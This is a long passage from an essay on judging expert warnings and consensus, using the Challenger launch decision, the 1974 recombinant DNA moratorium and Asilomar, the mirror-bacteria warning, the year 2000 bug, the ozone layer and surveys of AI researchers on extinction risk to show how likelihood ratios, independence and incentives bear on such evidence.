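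Vaughan's account is less helpful in explaining why Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich, even after his own deputy had suggested it. The Commission saw a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. But the two explanations overlap, since managers who regard a problem as routine have little reason to report it. Columbia's loss also supports Vaughan, because the motives of a few managers in 1986 can't explain why much the same thing happened seventeen years later. Cameras had recorded foam hitting the orbiter during launch, and worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. As Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited*, managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the damage would only mean repairs after landing.

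The two accounts give an outsider different reasons to distrust an organisation's official position. If managers are hiding dissent, an outsider can look for it by questioning staff in private, but private interviews may find only sincere agreement if the whole organisation has got used to a danger. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching in the cold, but many of them would probably have approved a launch on a warm day, with seals that were already failing to work as designed. Their agreement would have been honest but weak evidence, because the same run of safe landings had reassured them all. An outsider could have learned more by comparing the original design, in which the rings were not supposed to erode at all, with the damage that NASA had come to accept.

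### Whose agreement it was

Reports that "Thiokol" supported the launch concealed how few people at Thiokol had made the decision. Anyone who receives such a report should find out who was polled and at what level, and ask the people who did the technical work what they think and what they thought before their managers chose a position. The same applies to reports of an AI company's position, since its employees may disagree with its leaders.

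It also matters whether objectors could speak without penalty. Reinartz asked for objections only after Thiokol's managers had announced their decision, and while their most important customer was on the call. Suppose an engineer who agreed with the launch would certainly have stayed silent, and one who opposed it would have stayed silent nine times out of ten. Silence would then multiply the odds that the engineer agreed by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If opponents could have answered privately, and only one in ten would have stayed silent, silence would have multiplied the odds by ten.

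## Biologists who asked to stop: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers who warned about the company's product. When a group of American biologists warned about their own experiments in 1974, laboratories around the world stopped doing them. Fifty years later, another group of biologists asked that nobody create bacteria from mirror-image molecules, which some of them had worked towards. The 1974 fear turned out to be largely unfounded, but nobody has yet properly tested the fear about mirror bacteria.

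### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA at precise points and copy the joined pieces inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply in bacteria.

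In June 1971, Mertz described the plan at a workshop. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might carry tumour-virus genes into people's intestines. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed that part of the experiment that autumn.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They based their concern on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since few experimental data existed. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National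 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique. Their signatures made the letter more credible, because signing meant a sacrifice that someone who did not believe the warning would not make. The sacrifice was limited, though, because their rivals stopped too. Berg gave up more in 1971, when he waited although nobody else had promised to.

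### How Asilomar reached agreement

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists, and Berg had drawn up the final list.

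On the second day, a working group proposed detailed restrictions on many kinds of experiment. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which of its members had experience with bacteria that cause epidemics, and they admitted they probably had too little. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to take in such evidence.

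On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and warned that government would want a say. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers worked through the night on a provisional statement.

Berg had until noon the next day to get the statement accepted. The biologist Sydney Brenner suggested testing opinion on one sentence, that work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and nearly everyone raised a hand. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

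Only four or five people voted against. They included Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would become legislation. Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without the working group's strict categories. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The virologist Andrew Lewis had dissented in the other direction, writing a one-man minority report that asked for stricter conditions on work with animal viruses. The virus group then moved some way towards his position.

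The vote was good evidence that the participants could accept the rules, but weak evidence of how dangerous they thought the experiments were. Four or five objectors among roughly 130 scientists and other non-journalists looks like the kind of consensus that Dellsén considers stronger than unanimity. But people voted in public, against a deadline, on a text that the organisers would redraft. The day before, the lawyers had given them all the same reason to agree.

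### The polyoma experiments

In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed rules. These banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratories to sealed ones. They also required biological containment, which for riskier work meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, wrote in a memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because scientists needed to do the restricted experiments to find out how dangerous the work was.

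An NIH team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the best-known test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters but is not known to infect people. In a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected other mice with them, then tested the mice for antibodies to the virus. If the bacteria could deliver a working virus, the mice should have become infected.

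None of the mice became infected. The team also cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid and found that it could infect mice, so the DNA still worked and the mice were susceptible. The plasmid probably made a difference because polyoma's DNA forms a closed ring, which has to be opened to insert it into a plasmid. A mouse cell can close the ring again if it receives the viral DNA alone, but not while the plasmid is attached. The team then tested DNA containing two copies of the virus end to end, from which a cell can recover a complete ring. Some of these preparations did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself.

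A related experiment was less reassuring. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reports that the viral DNA caused markedly more tumours in young hamsters when it was cut within the gene for one of its proteins than when it was intact. So cutting a virus's DNA did not necessarily make it safer. But the experiment used DNA by itself, and did not show that bacteria could deliver it.

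The mouse experiments covered only one virus and one species of bacteria, but polyoma infects mice so easily that the team would probably have noticed even a small danger. Other evidence also suggested that the risk was low. Experts at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. That year, biologists also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria usually can't make working proteins from those genes.

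The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978, a few months before the main polyoma results were published, so those results were not the only reason. It relaxed them much further in the early 1980s.

### Whether the biologists were wrong

The 1974 letter said that the danger of recombinant DNA was unknown and that scientists should wait until someone had assessed it. The evidence counts heavily against the claim that recombinant DNA was very dangerous, but the letter never made that claim.

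Suppose one biologist in 1974 put the chance of a serious hazard at 90% and another put it at 2%. The first gave a harmless outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 98%, so the lack of disasters favors the second estimate by nearly ten to one. But both could have supported a pause, since even a 2% chance of a disaster can justify a short delay. The eleven signatures therefore didn't show that the signers expected a disaster.

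The conference's final statement was similarly cautious. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than the participants suspected.

The case for waiting also depends on how quickly and cheaply someone can do the tests. The polyoma results took more than four years, and meanwhile some researchers had to work in scarce high-containment laboratories. By the beginning of 1979, even Singer was complaining that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee overseeing the rules, estimates in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the rules set the field back by two or three years at most. He blames much of the delay on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the rules, and argues that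 nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm.

Critics also suspect that the biologists were protecting themselves from legislation. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that the meeting did not start setting guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. But according to Fredrickson, the working group presented its detailed restrictions the day before the lawyers' panel. Self-protection is also a poor explanation for the 1974 letter, which first drew legislators' attention, though it is a better explanation for the near-unanimous vote.

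A stronger criticism is that the conference excluded outsiders. At the meeting, biologists from the activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Walters concedes that the invitation list was narrow, but thinks the warning made the public more confident that scientists would be honest about risks. The NIH later added members with a wider range of views to its oversight committee.

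The disagreement continued at the fiftieth anniversary. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recalls that Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out. In an article about mirror life, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu (2025) argues that it would have been premature to ban gene cloning long before it produced insulin. His argument counts less against the 1974 letter, because a short pause on some experiments did not stop bacterial insulin from reaching patients in 1982.

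### The case against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

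In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, told Ornes that "everybody" there thought it was a cool idea. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation then awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells.

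In December 2024, Glass and 37 other researchers published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The paper's lead author, Kate Adamala, had shared in the 2019 grant. Many of the 38 researchers also contributed to a 299-page technical report.

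Their main argument is that mirror bacteria might evade the immune system. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body normally destroys them. Immune cells must first recognise the bacteria, using receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. In vertebrates, the cells then cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. Experiments have found that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. If whole mirror bacteria evaded the immune system in the same way, they could multiply unchecked inside people, animals and plants.

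Mirror bacteria would also need food, but some ordinary bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could too. Outside the body, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues conclude that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They think engineered safeguards would be inadequate, because someone could fairly easily remove them once a safe version existed.

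### How the warning spread

Ornes traces the warning largely to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a funder already studying catastrophic biological risks, began paying for Esvelt's research on biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022, Esvelt described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake in it. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could find one. In late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group asked experts to try to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

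Many of the biologists changed their minds. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. Hand became concerned after realising that the immune system might fail earlier, before it detected the mirror bacteria. According to the online essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people. Church later signed the warning.

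A warning about mirror cells is strongest as evidence when it comes from someone who wanted to build them. Suppose a biologist with a grant for the work would warn against it 30% of the time if it was dangerous and 3% of the time if it was safe. That warning has a likelihood ratio of 10. If a biosecurity specialist would warn 90% of the time if the work was dangerous and 60% of the time if it was safe, the ratio is only 1.5. AI companies' warnings are harder to interpret because the companies may also have commercial motives for making them.

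Many of the 38 signatories, however, had no plans to build mirror bacteria, so they gave nothing up. The warning also supports continued research on mirror molecules for medicine. Those who did give up the goal of building mirror bacteria were at least a decade from reaching it.

Their opinions were not independent either. Suppose a second grant holder, after hearing the first one's case, would agree 80% of the time if it was right and 50% of the time if it was wrong. The second warning would then multiply the likelihood ratio by only 1.6, giving the pair a combined ratio of 16 instead of the 100 they would have if their warnings were independent. The experts examined the reasons and looked for flaws instead of just copying one another. But Relman found that the argument was new to everyone he consulted, and people often miss the flaw in an argument they have just heard.

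The enthusiasm at the 2019 meeting had been even weaker evidence. Glass remembers that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended. At Asilomar, the working group that proposed strict rules had too little experience with epidemic bacteria, while Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics, offered reassuring evidence. Mirror life looked more dangerous once others consulted immunologists and infectious-disease specialists. In both cases, an outsider could have learned more by asking which specialists a group lacked than by counting those who agreed.

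### What the objectors dispute

Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins, and it is still years from succeeding. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and Zhu proposes waiting until someone can before deciding on restrictions. Zhu has an interest in the outcome, since restrictions could end the ribosome project, but the technical difficulties are real.

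Zhu also questions the immune argument, because bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive in the wild. He is quoted in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* as saying they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage".

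Despite these objections, the researchers agree on much of what to do. Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Zhu and other researchers have voluntarily committed not to create dangerous organisms of either handedness. The main practical dispute is over mirror ribosomes. Adamala sees them as a natural place to stop, while Zhu wants them for making drugs. At a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), even Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

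Since the warning, several American funders have refused to support work aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start early on laws and treaties because these take so long. Researchers behind the warning say they know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of creating mirror life (Think Global Health, *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*).

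Agreement about policy is weak evidence of how large the danger is. As in 1974, people with very different estimates of the danger can support the same precaution, especially if mirror bacteria offer few benefits that researchers could not get in other ways. At the National Academies workshop, participants noted that opinions varied widely on how the immune system would respond, and that there was a lack of evidence for assessing the threat.

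Nobody can safely repeat the polyoma approach by making mirror bacteria and giving them to mice. Researchers can instead test parts of the argument, for example by exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed experiments that would not bring mirror life closer. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but it considers the evidence on immune evasion less certain.

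If Zhu is right about glycans, experiments with mirror proteins alone would make the danger look greater than it is. Including mirror glycans in the tests would address this objection. If the immune system then responded strongly, the warning's central argument would be much weaker, however many people had signed it, and if it barely responded, the doubters would lose one of their best reasons for reassurance.

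## Warnings that were acted on: the year 2000 bug and the ozone layer

If nobody ever makes mirror bacteria, the absence of a mirror epidemic won't show whether the biologists were right. The same problem arises whenever people act on a warning. In the late twentieth century, governments and companies spent heavily to stop computers failing at the start of the year 2000, and gave up a profitable family of chemicals to protect the ozone layer. Neither disaster happened. Scientists can show that the ozone warning was right, but people still disagree about whether the computer warning was.

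Suppose the chance of a quiet outcome is 90% if a danger is real and people fix everything in time, and 98% if the danger was never real. A quiet outcome is then only 1.09 times as likely if the alarm was false, so it is almost no evidence of a false alarm. Places that did nothing are more informative. If an unprepared place has only a 20% chance of a quiet outcome when the danger is real, a quiet outcome there is 4.9 times as likely if the alarm was false. But if half of the places that looked unprepared had in fact made late repairs, their average chance of a quiet outcome under a real danger rises to 55%, and the ratio falls to 1.8. Much of the argument about the year 2000 bug is over how much repair work the apparently unprepared places had done.

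### Two-digit years

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, such a program would work out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from 99, but in 2000 it would subtract 60 from 00. Some systems went wrong before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88". Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the bug, explains that software errors were familiar, but this one could make very many systems fail at once.

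Hardly anyone disputed that the year 2000 bug existed. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) describes a "broad consensus" that it could do serious economic and social harm. But there was no consensus on whether whole electricity grids would fail, and a survey reported in Relias Media's *New survey sees no great healthcare ills* found "fundamental divisions of opinion" among people who worked on the problem.

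The most precise forecasts came from the research firm Gartner. In October 1998 its research director, Lou Marcoccio, told a U.S. Senate hearing that he expected 15% of organisations in the best-prepared countries, including the United States, to have at least one failure in a critical system, and two-thirds in the worst-prepared. Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely* lists Russia, China and India among the worst-prepared, and puts Japan and Germany at one half.

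*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent about $100 billion on the bug. Thomas puts worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion, but the evidence for that range is thin. Official forecasts had become much milder by the end of 1999, and in December the Cooperation Center expected only a moderate impact, according to Government Executive (1999).

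The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported problems after the date changed, none of which caused serious disruption. A video shop charged a customer $91,250 for a rental that seemed to be 100 years overdue. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, but a faulty repair was the cause.

### The quiet in unprepared places

The economist John Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger before 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money was wasted, because countries and firms that had done little also had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reports that about 1.5 million small businesses in the United States had not prepared. On the first working day of January,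 the government's help centre for small businesses took about 40 calls, roughly as many as on previous days.

Quiggin also used Gartner's forecast that 35% of failures would come during 1999 and the other 65% in 2000, which implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero. The claim that nobody had reported one is slightly too strong, because in December 1999 card machines across Britain rejected valid cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million. But the argument was available before 1 January 2000, and its conclusion was roughly right.

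One reply is that the countries where little went wrong depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues this about developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe, and adds that they were more used to coping with failures. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries, but calls it absurd for Italy.

Italy did spend money on the bug, however, though less than the United States. According to figures that Thomas quotes, it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line (a rough stand-in for the number of computers), compared with $195 per line in the United States. The real gap was probably wider, because the United States had also spent heavily before 1999. Bulgaria spent only $2 per line, so it is a better test of what happened when a country did almost nothing.

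Late repairs were also cheap. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2. The Cooperation Center reports that automated tools cut this to a few cents, and that latecomers did not need to retest equipment others had found harmless. Multinational companies helped too. Motorola showed its Asian suppliers where to look for faults and funded extra support for radio and paging networks in Italy. Some countries simply set their computers' clocks back.

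This explains how a late starter could be safe. It also suggests that some of the early spending was avoidable, although somebody had to pay for the first tools. But the explanation came after experts who had expected trouble abroad turned out to be wrong. In *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, Maggie Parent, who represented an investment bank in an international group working on the bug, admits that "we expected there to be some significant blowouts" in the countries that started late.

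The best evidence that the danger was real comes from tests done before 2000, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the lack of major failures in January 2000. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Visa found that about 10% of shops' card terminals couldn't handle cards expiring in 2000.

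These tests show that systems would have failed, but not that society would have broken down. The Swedish reactor failed by switching itself off, and Quiggin points out that engineers usually design critical equipment to fail in the safest available way. Faults were also rarer in some equipment than people had feared. Of the 832 industrial controllers Kraft tested, about 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. The Senate committee says estimates of the failure rate for embedded chips, the small processors inside other machines, fell from 2–3% in early 1999 to 0.001% by the end of the year. Yet Marcoccio had already given senators the lower figure, about one in 100,000, in October 1998.

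Quiggin's alternative for most systems was "fix on failure", which means repairing faults after they appear. This works well for a bus ticket machine, but some faults are hard to notice. From January 2000, a program in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages when assessing the risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and staff found the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the syndrome.

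The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin's *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, still exempts systems where a failure would be critical from "fix on failure", the policy of repairing systems only after they fail. The evidence supports repairing those systems in advance, and it counts against the forecasts of widespread disruption abroad. Nobody can say how much of the money was wasted, because hardly anyone seriously evaluated the spending afterwards.

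### Who gained from the alarm

Thomas thinks suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and services. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. Deloitte had so many consultants working for General Motors in Europe that it hired an aircraft hangar to hold them. Thomas's admission of exaggeration deserves more weight than his view that the work was necessary, because only the admission goes against his interest.

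Warnings about the year 2000 bug were weak evidence when they came from people who sold the repairs. Gartner also made money from the bug by selling advice on it, but its low estimate for embedded chips was bad for its business. An outsider who ignored everything Gartner said because of its motives would have missed one of the most accurate figures available.

Quiggin thinks sellers amplified an existing concern rather than creating the alarm. Fear of blame was a common cause of managers' support for the repairs. A manager who recommended waiting could lose their career if systems failed and would gain little if they didn't. One who repaired everything could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. The fear of lawsuits added to the pressure, especially in the United States, and by 1997 most audit firms were telling clients to get their critical systems certified.

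### The ozone hypothesis

Ozone in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. Since almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom can then go through two reactions:

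Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

The chemistry was sound, but the size of the effect was hard to calculate. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions, if they stayed constant, would eventually reduce ozone by about 7%. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979, then lowered it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

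Manufacturers used this uncertainty to argue against regulation. DuPont, the largest, argued that governments should not restrict a useful product because of an unproven hypothesis, much as Kehoe had argued about leaded petrol. But in 1975 it also promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were endangering health by depleting ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued to grow.

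In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the average amount of ozone in October over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Molina and Rowland's theory implied slow losses, greatest about 40 kilometres up, but the Antarctic loss was sudden and much lower down.

Scientists proposed three explanations, each with a different prediction about the air inside the hole. If chlorine was responsible, the air should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. If solar activity was responsible, it should contain a lot of nitrogen oxides. If winds were bringing in ozone-poor air from below, neither gas should be unusually high. In August and September 1987, NASA flew a high-altitude aircraft from southern Chile into the hole. Its instruments measured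 chlorine monoxide at more than 100 times normal levels and very little nitrogen oxide. By mid-September, ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. Ice clouds in the polar stratosphere, which the earlier models had left out, were turning chlorine into its destructive forms.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before these results were public. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments brought forward an almost complete ban to 1996.

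In 1986 DuPont accepted the idea of international limits on CFCs, but in early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Later that month, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone over the populated northern latitudes had fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that the panel's findings influenced the decision. But DuPont was also developing substitutes, and the treaty would force its competitors to give up CFCs too, so it gave up less by changing its position than it seemed to.

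### The world avoided

Scientists estimate what the treaty prevented by simulating a world without it. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, sunburn-causing radiation in the northern mid-latitude summer had more than doubled. A 2015 study led by Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds found that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

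The figure for 2065 depends on chemistry and on the assumption that production would have kept growing by 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. The simulation shows where unchecked growth would have led, but governments would probably have acted as the damage became obvious, and the simulation can't predict when.

The chemistry is much better established, because scientists can check the same kind of model against the real atmosphere. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the late 1990s and has since declined. Ozone has begun to recover in the upper stratosphere and in the Antarctic hole in September, though the hole still varies a lot from year to year. The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.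 If chlorine had not been responsible, there would be no reason for ozone to fall as chlorine rose and recover as it declined.

The world also acted on the ozone warning late enough for some of the predicted damage to occur, which made the warning easier to confirm than one people act on before any damage occurs.

### What forecasters need to record in advance

Ozone researchers could measure the loss because the station at Halley Bay had kept records since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Nobody kept a comparable record of computer failures. The Senate Special Committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report them. On the official international website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

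Forecasters also have to state what they assume people will do. When Gartner said that two-thirds of Russian organisations would have a critical failure, it did not give separate figures for organisations that stopped work in October 1998 and those that carried on. People could therefore treat a quiet January as proof either that the warning had worked or that it was wrong. The simulations of the ozone layer avoid this problem by giving separate results with and without the treaty.

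Governments could also have listed, say, 500 unimportant, isolated systems in 1999 and deliberately left them unrepaired. If those who gave the warning expected 10% to fail and the sceptics expected 0.1%, the first group would have predicted about 50 failures, and more than two or three would have surprised the sceptics. AI developers could similarly write down how often they expect a system to do harm without one of its safeguards, then run it that way in a sealed test.

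Both sides should also agree beforehand who will judge the result. In its 1975 promise, DuPont set a condition for stopping production, but it did not say how much ozone would have to disappear or who would decide whether the evidence was reputable. The company made that decision itself, thirteen years later.

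## What surveys of AI researchers have said about danger, 2009 to 2026

Few AI researchers have written forecasts precise enough to settle an argument later, but there is a long record of their opinions. Panels of leading researchers issued reassuring statements in 2009 and 2016. Thousands of researchers have answered surveys since 2016, and the results seem to range from widespread fear of human extinction to almost none. Much of the difference comes from whom the organisers asked and how they worded the questions.

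### Two reassuring panels and a warning

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. About two dozen researchers, most of them academic computer scientists, met at Asilomar in February 2009, including Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich. In an interim report that August, they were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would design better AI systems faster and faster, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. But they gave no probabilities or dates, and they wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems would do.

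The second statement came from the 2016 panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member panel, which was made up mostly of computer scientists. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat" to humankind. It wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future. The panel looked ahead only to 2030, so it left open whether later systems might be dangerous.

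The two verdicts were not independent, because Stone and several other members had also sat on the 2009 panel, and Horvitz had proposed and funded the Stanford study.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement, which Field (2025) quotes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

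The warning does not strictly contradict the 2016 report, since a danger can deserve priority without being imminent. But it is a recommendation without a probability, so readers cannot tell how large the signatories thought the risk was. The list of signatures also leaves out everyone who read the statement and declined to sign. Survey organisers can ask for a probability and can approach people whatever their views.

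### The 5% median

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran the best-known surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two, it wrote to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 people replied in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it widened the 2023 survey to six conferences and journals and contacted about 20,000 researchers. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%.

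AI Impacts worded the question about extinction in four ways in 2023:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

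Each respondent received the last question and, at random, one of the other three.

The 10% is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But naming a cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely, and it doubled the median.

Wording can matter much more than that. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which some participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than other participants did. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1% in its survey, not 5%. It adds that nobody knows which format gives more reliable answers.

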